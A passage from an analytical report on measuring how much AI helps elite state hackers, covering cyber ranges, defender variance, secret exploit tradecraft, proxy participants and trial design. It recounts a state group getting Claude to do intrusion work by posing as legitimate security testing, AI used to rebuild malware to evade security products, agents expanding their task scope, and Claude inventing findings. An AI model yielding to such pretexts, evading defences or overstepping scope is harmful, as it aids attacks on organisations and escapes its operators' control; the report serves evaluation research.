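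Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some of whom work for companies behind the smaller model and one of the ranges, argue that defended ranges will stay challenging as AI improves because attackers and defenders draw on the same advances. They are probably right, but the score then measures the attacker's strength relative to the defender's. If both improve equally, it stays the same even though the attacker has become far more dangerous to an organisation with ordinary defences. Evaluators would have to keep the defender fixed to measure the attacker's progress, and a fixed defender eventually becomes too easy to beat.

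### Human defenders

Human defenders vary as well. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the same authorised attack plan against two infrastructure organisations at once. At one, staff took infected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the attackers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed. They gained control of the main Windows network at both. The organisations also differed in other ways, so the defenders' skill may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a test against either one alone would have been very misleading about how well the attackers avoided detection.

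Running the test again against the same defenders does not solve this problem. If evaluators use D defending teams and run the attack R times against each, the uncertainty in the average score comes from two sources:

variance of the average = (variance between teams) / D + (variance between runs against one team) / (D × R)

Suppose an attacker stays hidden half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between defending teams and 40 points between runs against the same team. A hundred runs against one team would estimate that average with a standard error of about 30 points, compared with about 11 points for fifty runs split evenly across ten teams.

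Hiring ten professional security teams is expensive, and the teams that guard the targets elite operators care about have little time to take part. Evaluators could test each team against attackers with AI and attackers without it, which would cancel out much of the difference in skill between teams. But a team learns from the first attack, so evaluators would need to vary the order and probably use a fresh network each time.

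Published human comparisons are much smaller. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders with five people who had experience analysing computer logs. Three faced one attack strategy and two faced another, and all five had only a monitoring dashboard and a web form with a fixed list of responses. The group was too small and its tools too limited to represent the defenders of a government network.

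### Alarms, equipment and patience

UK AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. Adding one would be easy, because ordinary monitoring software already records alerts and evaluators could end a run after a certain number. Choosing that number is harder. At the organisation that never responded to CISA, real alerts were buried among thousands of false alarms. A simulated network without real users probably produces few false alarms, so a strict limit could overstate an attacker's chance of being caught in practice. Simulating users helps, as in the experiment with five human defenders, but evaluators still have to decide how closely to assume defenders are watching.

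Testing on unfamiliar equipment costs more. For NATO's sixteenth Locked Shields exercise, the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, prepared a power generation system with nearly 70 physical industrial control devices and 100 virtual machines. Computer Weekly reports that 16 teams had to defend it while keeping the power running, a requirement that would have ruled out the block-everything defence in the AI experiment. Evaluators can copy virtual machines freely, but to run ten attempts at once on physical equipment, they need ten sets of it. They would also need specialists who know the equipment well enough to build a fair task and to restore the equipment after each attempt.

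Patience is the hardest thing to test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran some sessions for 60 minutes and used other ranges designed for exercises of 4 to 24 hours, but elite operations can last months or years. Ten attempts of three months each would take two and a half years if run one after another, and by then newer models would have replaced the ones in the test. Running them at the same time would require ten networks with believable users and staff throughout. Shortening the attempts would remove much of the work that requires patience, such as keeping access while the target replaces machines, changes passwords and hires new people.

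Evaluators could still test parts of a long operation separately. For example, they could start an attacker inside a network that has just had a major update and see whether the attacker can keep its access. This would miss problems that build up slowly, but it would cost far less than a three-month exercise.

### Where the human times come from

UK AISI has timed people on just over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite, the short self-contained tasks it uses for time horizons. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates of how long the task would take. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and UK AISI has only a few human timings for them. The 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate.

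An estimate based on a few experts' times can easily be wrong by a large factor. If two thirds of experts take between half and twice the typical time for a task, an estimate from one expert will be off by more than a factor of two about a third of the time. Averaging three experts' times, on a scale that treats doubling and halving alike, narrows the likely error to a factor of about 1.5.

In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If the human times for long tasks were all double their true values, models would reach a given time horizon about 4.7 months later than the trend suggests. UK AISI found that the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any single model. That check doesn't test the human times, because every model's score depends on them.

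Collecting more human completion times for the longest tasks in the current suite would help little, though, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview already solve nearly all of them. Better estimates would show how long those tasks take people but not how much longer a task the models could solve.

The times are also estimates for experts in general. An elite team with suitable software already written might finish The Last Ones in much less than 20 hours, or take longer to avoid setting off alarms. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a study in which ARTEMIS, a system of several AI agents, outperformed 9 of 10 human participants in finding weaknesses in a university network of 8,000 machines. Having people do the same work is much better than estimating their times, but the study had only ten participants and doesn't show how an elite team would have done.

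### Whether human uplift still matters

These results raise the objection that, once agents can carry out attacks alone, evaluators should measure what the agents can do rather than their uplift to human operators. A government could run as many copies of an agent as it can afford. At the median price of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, $1 million would buy nearly 6,000 runs. OpenAI already defines its highest cyber risk level by what a model can do without human intervention.

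But the published tests start after someone has done part of the work. An elite team chooses the target and decides what is worth stealing, whereas the models on Zero Energy received one precise goal. The earlier ranges assumed that the attacker was already in the network, and the router error had much the same effect on Zero Energy. Mathur quotes UK AISI's view that a real attacker would still have to get initial access and avoid or outpace any security team. An elite team also contributes its private tools and checks the agent's work. Checking matters especially in covert operations, because agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents expand the scope of their task, which could expose an operation or set off a diplomatic crisis.

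Some of these contributions look more durable than others. On Zero Energy, the models built and repaired their own tools. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days by itself in a test on recently disclosed flaws, so a state's private stock of flaws may become less of an advantage. UK AISI plans a test that starts outside the network, which will show whether models can gain access on their own. Choosing targets and deciding how much risk of discovery to accept will probably stay with people for longer, because those choices depend on what a government wants.

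Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics of Mythos Preview point to GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and whose launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This suggests that benchmark scores alone don't determine how much damage follows a model's release. But it is weak evidence about elite operators, because a successful covert operation may stay hidden for years.

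The objection does change how evaluators could measure uplift. An agent's own score sets a minimum for novices who hand it the whole task, and it gives a useful minimum for an elite team too if the agent outperforms the team:

uplift to the team ≥ agent's result alone − team's result without AI

Suppose an elite team would get into a hardened network within a month 20% of the time, and an agent 60% of the time, with the same chance of detection. Access to the agent would then raise the team's success rate by at least 40 percentage points, and no one would have to test people and agents together to show this. But the calculation requires the team's success rate without AI, and none of the range results above includes an elite team.

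## Why the best tradecraft is missing from the tests

An elite team's success rate without AI depends heavily on its tradecraft, meaning the methods, tools and habits that let operators get in, stay hidden and reach an objective. States keep their best tradecraft secret, so designers of public tests have to leave it out.

### What top-tier operations rely on

The zero-day is the best-known element of elite tradecraft. Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four of them in Microsoft software, as Ablon and Bogart note in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). Attackers need zero-days mainly for targets that install security fixes promptly. Against slower organisations, a flaw that the vendor has already fixed is often enough.

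An exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, only gets the team in. To keep access and do its work, the team needs an implant, a program that stays on the target's machine. Implants are hard to maintain, and an unreliable one can crash the machine and damage the operation. Ablon and Bogart mention one estimate of $1 million per implant.

Teams also rehearse. Some developers try an exploit about 1,000 times on each combination of software version and settings. For ordinary office software, this takes little more than a set of virtual machines, but for rare equipment, the team has to get hold of the equipment itself. Rehearsal is also limited by what the team knows about the target, such as what software it runs and which security products might interfere.

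An elite team may know a real target far better than a trial participant knows a public test range. In that respect the range is harder than a real target, but its lack of security staff makes it easier. Tests on public ranges are also too short to show whether a team can stay hidden in a network for a long time.

AI could help with tradecraft that the tests leave out, such as keeping exploits usable when vendors change their software. Ablon and Bogart list this work among the costs of an exploit. A model that halved the work could matter a great deal to a state with a large stock of exploits, but testers could measure the saving only if they had private exploits to update.

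### What outsiders know about private exploits

Ablon and Bogart's RAND study comes closest to a public inventory of such tools. A private research group, under the pseudonym BUSBY, gave them records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Some of the group's researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products. But the records left out another 20 to 30 operationally sensitive exploits, and in most cases the analysts lacked permission to run an exploit to see whether it still worked. Instead, they searched public sources for signs that someone else had found the flaw, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each.

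| Status of the flaw in March 2016 | Exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly unknown | 79 | 38.2% |
| Publicly known | 83 | 40.1% |
| Removed from newer versions by chance when the vendor revised the code | 21 | 10.1% |
| Uncertain | 24 | 11.6% |

According to the study's summary, over half of the flaws were publicly unknown. In the detailed counts, the share is 38%, or 60% if every flaw in the last two rows was also publicly unknown.

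Flaws became public an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY discovered them. This estimate uses the 127 exploits with complete enough dates and allows for flaws that were still secret when the data ended. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart also give a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years for the life of any given exploit, but that range can only describe the uncertainty in the average, since a quarter of the flaws were public within about 18 months.

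In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. At that rate every year, the average life would be about 17 years, not 6.9. The 5.7% is a median, and a few years with much higher rates probably explain part of the gap. The study is therefore better evidence that such flaws last for years than of exactly how long they last.

A separate RAND study of publicly catalogued flaws found an average life span of about 1,100 days (three years) for those in IT infrastructure, longer than for those in other kinds of software. The two studies may define life span differently, but the difference between their results suggests that the public catalogue is not a representative sample of the flaws that sophisticated groups keep.

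BUSBY is only one group, and Ablon cautioned in 2017 conference slides on the study that the results apply only to similar collections. The data also end in 2016, long before models could find zero-days on their own.

Most other public evidence about state operations comes from incident reports, which cover only operations that someone detected. Suppose a state runs 100 operations, 20 careful ones that use its best tradecraft and 80 that use ordinary methods, and defenders detect 5% of the careful operations and 50% of the ordinary ones. Analysts would have 1 careful operation and 40 ordinary ones to study. Careful operations would make up a fifth of the state's activity but about 2% of the known incidents. A test modelled on those incidents would mostly measure ordinary methods, and its one careful example would be an operation that had failed to avoid detection.

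### What the secrecy does to a test

Without access to real tools and targets, test designers have to invent the task. If they plant a flaw, the person or model taking the test knows there is something to find, which a researcher looking for a zero-day in a real product does not. Real research can also take unexpected turns that a short exercise leaves out. Ablon and Bogart describe developers who kept flaws they couldn't yet use and returned to them when the vendor released new code, in case a change had made the flaws usable.

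Elite tradecraft is also hard to score. Recovering the flag proves success in a CTF, but an expert has to judge whether an operation was quiet and reliable enough to use against a government. Most of the people best able to write the marking scheme can't share what they know, and public records are a poor substitute. In one case, the public catalogue listed a flaw as a way to crash a system, but BUSBY found that it could give an attacker greater privileges. A grader who relied on the catalogue could have marked the better answer wrong.

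Test designers struggle to set the difficulty of a task without results from people at the right level. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a promising flaw into a reliable exploit, not counting the time spent finding the flaw, but the times ranged from 1 day to 955. According to Ablon, no characteristic of the flaws predicted development time with statistical significance, probably because the data were limited. A designer therefore can't tell from the type of flaw whether an elite team would need a day or a year.

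The missing baseline is probably the most serious problem. In the earlier example, an agent that got into a network 60% of the time added at least 40 points for a team that managed 20% alone. With a private exploit for the network's firewall, the team might manage 70% alone, and the calculated minimum gain would be minus 10 points, which is too low to be useful. Outsiders can't tell which case applies, and the BUSBY records don't settle it because they list exploits but not the operations that used them.

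The team with the private exploit could still gain from the agent in a way that success rates don't measure. If the agent found another way in, the team could save its exploit for a harder target.

### Publishing a task spoils it

Real tradecraft would lose much of its value if a state released it to improve a public test, because vendors would fix the flaws and defenders would start looking for the tools. Ablon and Bogart write that an experienced developer can often find a flaw after hearing only that a particular piece of code contains one. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, on the US government process for deciding which flaws to disclose, also lists the possible exposure of operational secrets as a drawback of disclosure.

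Publication also makes the task a worse test of AI. Once a solution is online, it can enter the training data of later models, which may then recall the answer without working it out. If a model always solves the tasks it remembers, its score is:

score = share remembered + (1 − share remembered) × success rate on unfamiliar tasks

A model that solves 40% of unfamiliar tasks and remembers the solutions to 30% of the test would score 58%.

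Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows some older Cybench scores adjusted downwards because of contamination. To avoid this problem, Irregular keeps its own expert-designed tasks private. On the hardest of these, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that year, so memorised solutions are unlikely to account for most of their progress on hacking challenges. However, outsiders can't inspect the private tasks, so they have to trust Irregular's judgement of how hard they are.

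Memorised answers distort estimates of uplift more for elite operators than for novices. A novice benefits from getting a published method from a model, but an elite operator probably knows the method already, so a score that depends on recall overstates what the model would add.

Evaluators can check whether a model is recalling solutions by changing the details of old tasks, or by comparing its scores on old tasks and new ones of equal difficulty. The comparison works well enough for ordinary challenges, but at the elite level nobody can be confident that two tasks are equally difficult. New tasks also don't stay new for long, particularly when an agent can search the web.

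### Stand-ins for secret tradecraft

Recently patched flaws are probably the most practical substitute. Evaluators install an unpatched version of a program and ask a person or model to find or exploit a flaw that became public after the model's training. The software is real, and evaluators can use the fix to see where the flaw was, which helps them check answers.

But somebody has already found and reported each of these flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who hunt for flaws for private use may look for different ones, or use different techniques, than people who report them. Software that tests programs automatically, for example, often finds different flaws from those a person finds by reading code. A test built from reported flaws could therefore overstate how well AI finds the kind that states keep secret.

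Former state operators can judge whether a task resembles real work, but because of their secrecy obligations, they may find it easier to reject an unrealistic task than to write a realistic one. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Ablon shows that the type of memory flaw that BUSBY exploited shifted after software makers introduced new protections around 2007. An operator who left a few years before such a change would describe older techniques. Former operators who take the test themselves don't have their old agency's tools and colleagues, so their results without AI will be too low, which may exaggerate what AI adds.

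Commercial exploit developers are more likely to be up to date, at least on building exploits. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart reported that people in the trade believed that about two dozen companies sold exploits to the US and its allies, and that the number was falling. These developers can judge how hard an exploit is to build, and some could supply unpublished ones.

Buyers of exploits generally demand exclusivity, so a developer who gave an exploit to evaluators might be unable to sell it to a government. The exploits evaluators could get are probably not the best ones. One development team estimated that half of its exploits went unsold, and unsold exploits may be what evaluators could afford. Being skilled at building exploits also doesn't mean knowing how to stay hidden in a network for a year.

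Evaluators would do better to combine these substitutes than to rely on one. A former operator could remove tasks based on patched flaws that no state team would try to exploit, and an exploit developer could estimate how long the remaining tasks should take. The evaluators would still be testing only parts of an operation, with their best guess at how the parts fit together.

### State operations with public tools

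This secrecy matters less if states seldom need their best tradecraft. Ablon and Bogart say many, perhaps most, offensive operations use known flaws. Using a rare exploit risks revealing it, so an agency has good reason to save it for targets it can't breach any other way. For the rest of its work, public challenges and ranges test roughly the right skills.

The best-documented example involving AI is the campaign by a group called GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The operators chose the targets, built a framework that split the work into small tasks, and told Claude it was helping with legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people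 approved the main steps. In one illustrative sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Its custom work went mainly into connecting these tools to Claude. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes one critic, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* added that Anthropic had not named any of the tools.

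The criticism is fair as a point about novelty, but it also strengthens the case for open testing, because a state-sponsored group got into important targets, including government agencies, with the kind of tools any evaluator can put in a cyber range.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's later analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, makes a similar point. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 catalogued attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the way the group had AI carry out one stage after another. The score isn't independent evidence, because it is Anthropic's own and Claude graded part of it. Still, the finding suggests that evaluators would learn more about such a group from a whole simulated network than from separate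 puzzles.

The campaign provides no baseline for what the operators could have done without AI. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, pointed out that outsiders don't know which tasks AI accelerated and which ones standard tools could have handled. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. How much AI helped depends heavily on what ordinary automation could have done.

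Suppose the campaign took 100 units of work, of which Claude did 85 and people did 15:

| Share of Claude's work that ordinary scripts could have done | Human work needed without Claude | Gain in output per unit of human work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 units | 6.7 times |
| Half | 57.5 units | 3.8 times |
| Nine tenths | 23.5 units | 1.6 times |

None of these figures includes building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part. Claude also exaggerated findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its results. Irregular interprets the campaign as showing that a model can significantly increase a skilled team's effectiveness and throughput. Some gain in throughput seems likely, but the published evidence fits either a modest gain or a large one.

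The case also reveals little about the same state's best teams. Anthropic could see only the activity that went through Claude, and it found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic could not see the long covert phase, where secret tradecraft probably matters most.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own system, and she inferred that the group using Claude wanted to be noticed. That motive is speculative, since the group may have found that Claude worked better than the alternatives. But if the most careful teams do use private models, no AI company's misuse reports will include them.

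Later cases suggest that public models can also help with a state's own tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard. The operator used AI to check whether security products had flagged its malware, and then to rebuild the malware automatically so that those products would miss it. Evaluators could measure part of this benefit without secret code by commissioning a harmless program that needs constant changes to keep working, then timing experienced developers as they maintain it with and without AI. The developers without AI should still have ordinary scripts and automation.

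## Why elite operators rarely take part in trials

Trials that time experienced developers with and without AI depend on those developers agreeing to take part, and elite state operators seem to be absent from published trials. The RAND trial left them out because it studied lower-skilled attackers, but evaluators who want to include them face several obstacles. Most use proxies, who take the test in place of elite operators. These are usually security professionals, such as penetration testers (who break into systems with the owner's permission), or people who have done well in security competitions.

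### Who can sign up

Highly skilled people are scarce even in studies of hacking competitions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers 41 participants, of whom 3 rated as experts and 17 had never entered such a competition. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) includes an unpaid survey of 29 people who had attempted the challenges in Austria's national contest, about four of whom called themselves experts. State operators are a much smaller group than competition entrants. Evaluators also can't recruit the operators of a rival state, whose uplift may worry them most.

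Legal duties keep many elite operators out of trials. In the United States, people with access to classified information sign nondisclosure agreements that still bind them after they leave. Agencies such as the NSA and the CIA review what current and former staff write before they publish it, and intelligence staff generally need permission for outside work. A government could test its own cleared staff, but the results would probably be secret too.

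Nobody seems to have measured how many people these rules keep out of cyber trials, but much weaker confidentiality duties already keep people out of research. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) invited 53 specialists to interviews about uplift studies, and 16 agreed to talk for about an hour. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, despite repeated invitations, which Paskov and colleagues attributed to limits on what company staff may disclose. They also expected 3 of the 16 studies they discussed to stay unpublished for proprietary or security reasons.

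A trial also collects information that an operator has to hide. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues logged participants' clicks, the parts of a program they visited and the names they gave to pieces of code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, noting what developers were doing about every 10 seconds. Such records help explain why AI did or didn't help. If a foreign intelligence service obtained similar records of a state operator, it would learn how the operator works.

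Basque and colleagues kept their recordings on restricted servers and don't release individual data even on request. This protects participants from outsiders, but the researchers still hold the data and had an email address for each person. An operator who took part anyway might hold back their best methods. The operator's result without AI would then be too low, and the trial would overstate uplift if the model supplied a substitute for those methods. The researchers also couldn't easily confirm that a volunteer was an elite operator, because the proof would be classified.

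Researchers can pay for some expert time. Becker and colleagues paid developers $150 an hour. Basque and colleagues gave each participant a $50 gift card for about 2.3 hours' work on average, and ran their study in a web browser because expert reverse engineers are hard to find and schedule. At $150 an hour, 45 experts working two eight-hour days each would cost $108,000, which a government could easily afford. But the agency would lose 720 hours of its specialists' time for operations, and an agency already short of specialists has good reason to refuse.

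### Refusing to work without AI

A newer obstacle is that skilled people no longer want to be in the control arm, and the best evidence for this comes from METR's trials with software developers. In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task, so every developer worked under both conditions.

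In a trial by Becker and colleagues, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown seems partly due to how well they knew their projects. AI slowed them more on the tasks they were most familiar with, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI might also slow an elite operator using private tools that they know thoroughly. However, the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this setting. They also noted that developers who relied heavily on AI might have been less likely to join.

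Developers' reluctance to work without AI became a serious problem when METR repeated its trial. The second trial began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed also said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off regardless of AI.

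The 10 returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose 100 tasks each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts 60 of them to nine hours and the other 40 to five. The average saving is 26%. If developers withhold 30 of those 40 tasks, the trial would report a saving of about 16%.

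Elite operators who have built AI into their daily work might refuse in the same way, which would make measured uplift too low. Those who agreed could bias the result upward, because without AI they would have to return to older tools they no longer practise with, and would do worse than a team that had never adopted AI. Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as AI. Becker and colleagues banned code completion based on language models but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. This choice would be much harder for an agency whose own flaw-finding software contains a language model.

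METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't withhold. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce bias from which tasks developers submit, but it would increase bias from which developers take part and make a gain harder to detect. Short, well-paid sessions on fixed tasks seem most suitable for security experts, though participants would no longer be doing their own work, which was the main strength of the 2025 trial.

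Asking people how much AI helps them would remove the need for a control arm. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains are this large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial worked 19% more slowly with AI but thought they were faster. That result is a good reason not to rely on operators' opinions alone.

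### A trial with expert reverse engineers

Basque and colleagues came closer to the skills of elite operators in a study presented at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium. They studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use this skill to find flaws in software.

Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 practitioners. Of these, 51 took part in the experiment, and the analysis included 48 of them, half self-described experts and half self-described novices. The recruits included students, researchers from eight universities and staff of six security companies. Each person examined two small programs, with AI help on one chosen at random, and then explained in writing how an attacker could obtain the hidden flag. Two graders scored the explanations from 0 to 8, and the "understanding rate" was each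 score divided by the minutes spent.

AI raised the novices' rate from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a gain of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. With AI, the novices no longer differed significantly from the experts. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Basque and colleagues elsewhere give the novices' rate without AI as 0.06. That may be an average over both programs, but if it is the right baseline, the gain is closer to 17% than to 98%.

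The experts' rate rose only slightly with AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. AI seems to have shifted their effort. Experts with AI got through four functions that implemented standard published algorithms much faster, but took several times as long on two functions with custom logic. The ceiling effect doesn't explain the small gain, because experts without AI averaged 4.79 out of 8.

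Participants who asked the AI to find vulnerabilities tended to score lower. Three participants reported a flaw that the AI had invented, and they spent far longer than average on that code. Struggling participants may have asked for this help more often, so the requests didn't necessarily cause the low scores. Still, finding flaws is a large part of what a state team would want from a model.

EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, compares the experts' result with METR's slowdown in its summary and concludes that checking and correcting the model can take experts as much time as the model saves. This seems right for the models in the two studies, which date from 2024 and early 2025, but results from the returning developers in METR's second trial give some reason to think that newer models save experts more time than they take to check and correct. EURECOM's summary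 also overstates one finding by attributing false leads to AI suggestions in about 20% of sessions. The paper reports mistakes in 20 of 96 written solutions, half of them by people working without AI.

The conditions were also artificial. Participants could read the programs but not run them or use a debugger. They mostly used the researchers' prompts, and the programs lacked the deliberate obfuscation that makes some real software hard to analyse. These limits affected people with and without AI, so they don't explain the null result on their own, but an expert with a full set of tools might use a model quite differently.

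### What the NeuroGrid contest shows about elite teams

The NeuroGrid contest was much larger, with 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams. Hack The Box argues in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, that AI's speed advantage grows with skill. It reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved a given challenge, 186% faster in the top 10%, and 312% faster in the top 5%. The last number is the source of the 4.1-fold figure. However, Help Net Security reports that AI teams were marginally slower across all solving teams, which is hard to reconcile with Hack The Box's account.

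In these results, "elite" refers to a team's final ranking in NeuroGrid. An average operator whose agent did most of the work could finish among the best AI teams and count as elite, so comparing the best AI teams with the best human teams doesn't show how much AI helps people of a given skill level. To measure uplift, Hack The Box would need to rank teams by skill before the contest, for example by their results in earlier competitions without AI.

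The elite group was probably very small as well. If Hack The Box calculated the top 5% separately for AI and human teams, the group had about 6 AI teams and 48 human teams. The speeds also cover only teams that solved each challenge, so they have the same bias as finishing times that leave out everyone who failed.

Teams chose whether to compete with AI agents. Connecting an agent to the contest takes some skill, and people who had practised with one were probably keener to enter as an AI team, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Some of the strongest hackers may have preferred to compete without AI, which would understate it. Random assignment would deal with both problems, but teams that had prepared an agent might not agree to compete without it.

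The ratio of AI to human solve rates also depends on how it is calculated. AI teams solved 27% of challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Hack The Box reports 3.2 because it calculates the ratio for each challenge and then averages those ratios. A challenge that 10% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve contributes a ratio of 10, so a few challenges that hardly any human team solved can raise the average a lot.

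Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells training and exercises for security staff and AI agents, and the briefing advises executives to invest in training their staff to use AI, so the claim that AI helps highly trained people most suits its business. The claim may still be true, and the company also published less flattering results, including that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Independent researchers could check the claim if the company published each team's solve times and earlier record.

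### How far proxies stand in for state operators

These groups resemble elite operators in different ways. The reverse engineers did work that a state analyst also does, though on small programs for about an hour at a time. NeuroGrid's best teams are probably close to state specialists at solving technical puzzles. METR's developers aren't attackers, but they had the most realistic working conditions because they used code they had known for years, much as an operator uses familiar tools.

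Uplift measured in a proxy group carries over best to state operators when both groups do the same task. If a new model helps professional reverse engineers understand an unfamiliar program, it will probably help a state analyst do so too, provided the analyst doesn't already have better software for the job. A gain on a whole intrusion carries over less well, because penetration testers usually work within an agreed scope and for a limited time, and getting caught has much milder consequences for them than for a state team.

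Trials that use other skilled people as proxies for elite state operators could be biased in either direction. A state team has more ways to succeed without AI, such as private exploits, so proxies may overstate its uplift. But it also has more people to check a model's output and more money to build the model into its systems, so proxies may understate it. Proxies are therefore more useful for finding out which tasks a model helps skilled people with than for estimating how much a particular state would gain.

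Evaluators could improve screening by setting a qualifying test well above the level of ordinary professionals, though fewer people would pass it. Basque and colleagues relied on participants' own descriptions of their expertise, then checked them. The self-described experts averaged six years' experience, compared with two for the novices, and understood the programs better without AI. Outperforming those novices is weak evidence that they could represent an intelligence agency's operators.

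### Testing the same people with and without AI

When participants are scarce, evaluators can use each one twice. In a crossover trial, every person does one task with AI and another without it, in random order. Each person then serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between people mostly cancel out. For tasks that people finish, a convenient measure is the difference in the logarithms of their two times:

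d = ln(time without AI) − ln(time with AI)

A value of 0.69 means that the person worked twice as fast with AI. If SD is the standard deviation of d across people and g is the typical speed-up, the number of people needed is roughly:

people = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / (ln g)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the same as in the earlier formula for separate groups. We assume an SD of 0.8, so about two thirds of people have a personal speed-up within a factor of 2.2 of the typical one. The last column shows what happens if results vary more.

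| Typical speed-up with AI | People needed if SD = 0.8 | People needed if SD = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 | 24 |
| 1.4 times | 45 | 100 |
| 1.2 times | 151 | 340 |

Evaluators have to estimate the SD from the same small group, so they should add about two people to each figure, for a total of 13 to detect a doubling of speed and 47 to detect a 1.4-fold gain. With separate groups, similar assumptions required about 32 people in total for a doubling and 136 for a 1.4-fold gain. A crossover trial therefore makes it realistic to test for a large speed-up among experts, but testing for a modest one still takes more experts than most evaluators could recruit. The SD may also be higher than 0.8 for work such as exploit development, where BUSBY's times varied enormously.

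Basque and colleagues' NDSS finding that AI had no significant effect on experts is compatible with a moderate gain. By the same arithmetic, a trial of 24 experts with an SD of 0.8 would reliably detect only a gain of about 1.6-fold or more. They also seem to have compared the results with and without AI as if they came from different people, which loses some of the benefit of testing each person twice.

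Detecting a gain is also easier than measuring its size. If 11 people worked twice as fast with AI on average, the 95% confidence interval for the speedup would run from about 1.2 to 3.4 times. That would show that AI helps, but a government would probably respond differently to a speedup of 1.2 times than to one of 3.4 times.

Evaluators can make do with fewer people by giving each person more tasks. The variance of d has two parts, because AI helps some people more than others and because any single pair of tasks is a noisy test:

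SD² = (variance between people) + (variance between pairs of tasks) / (pairs per person)

Suppose the first variance is 0.09 and the second is 0.55, so the SD for one pair is 0.8. Detecting a 1.4-fold gain would then take about 45 people doing one pair each, or about 11 people doing eight pairs each. But if every task took an eight-hour day, the 11 people would work 1,408 hours in total and the 45 people only 720. METR's first trial gained much of its precision by giving each developer about 15 tasks, but those tasks averaged two hours. Giving each person more tasks makes sense when experts are few but available, and less so when their employer can spare them for only a day or two.

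### Learning between rounds

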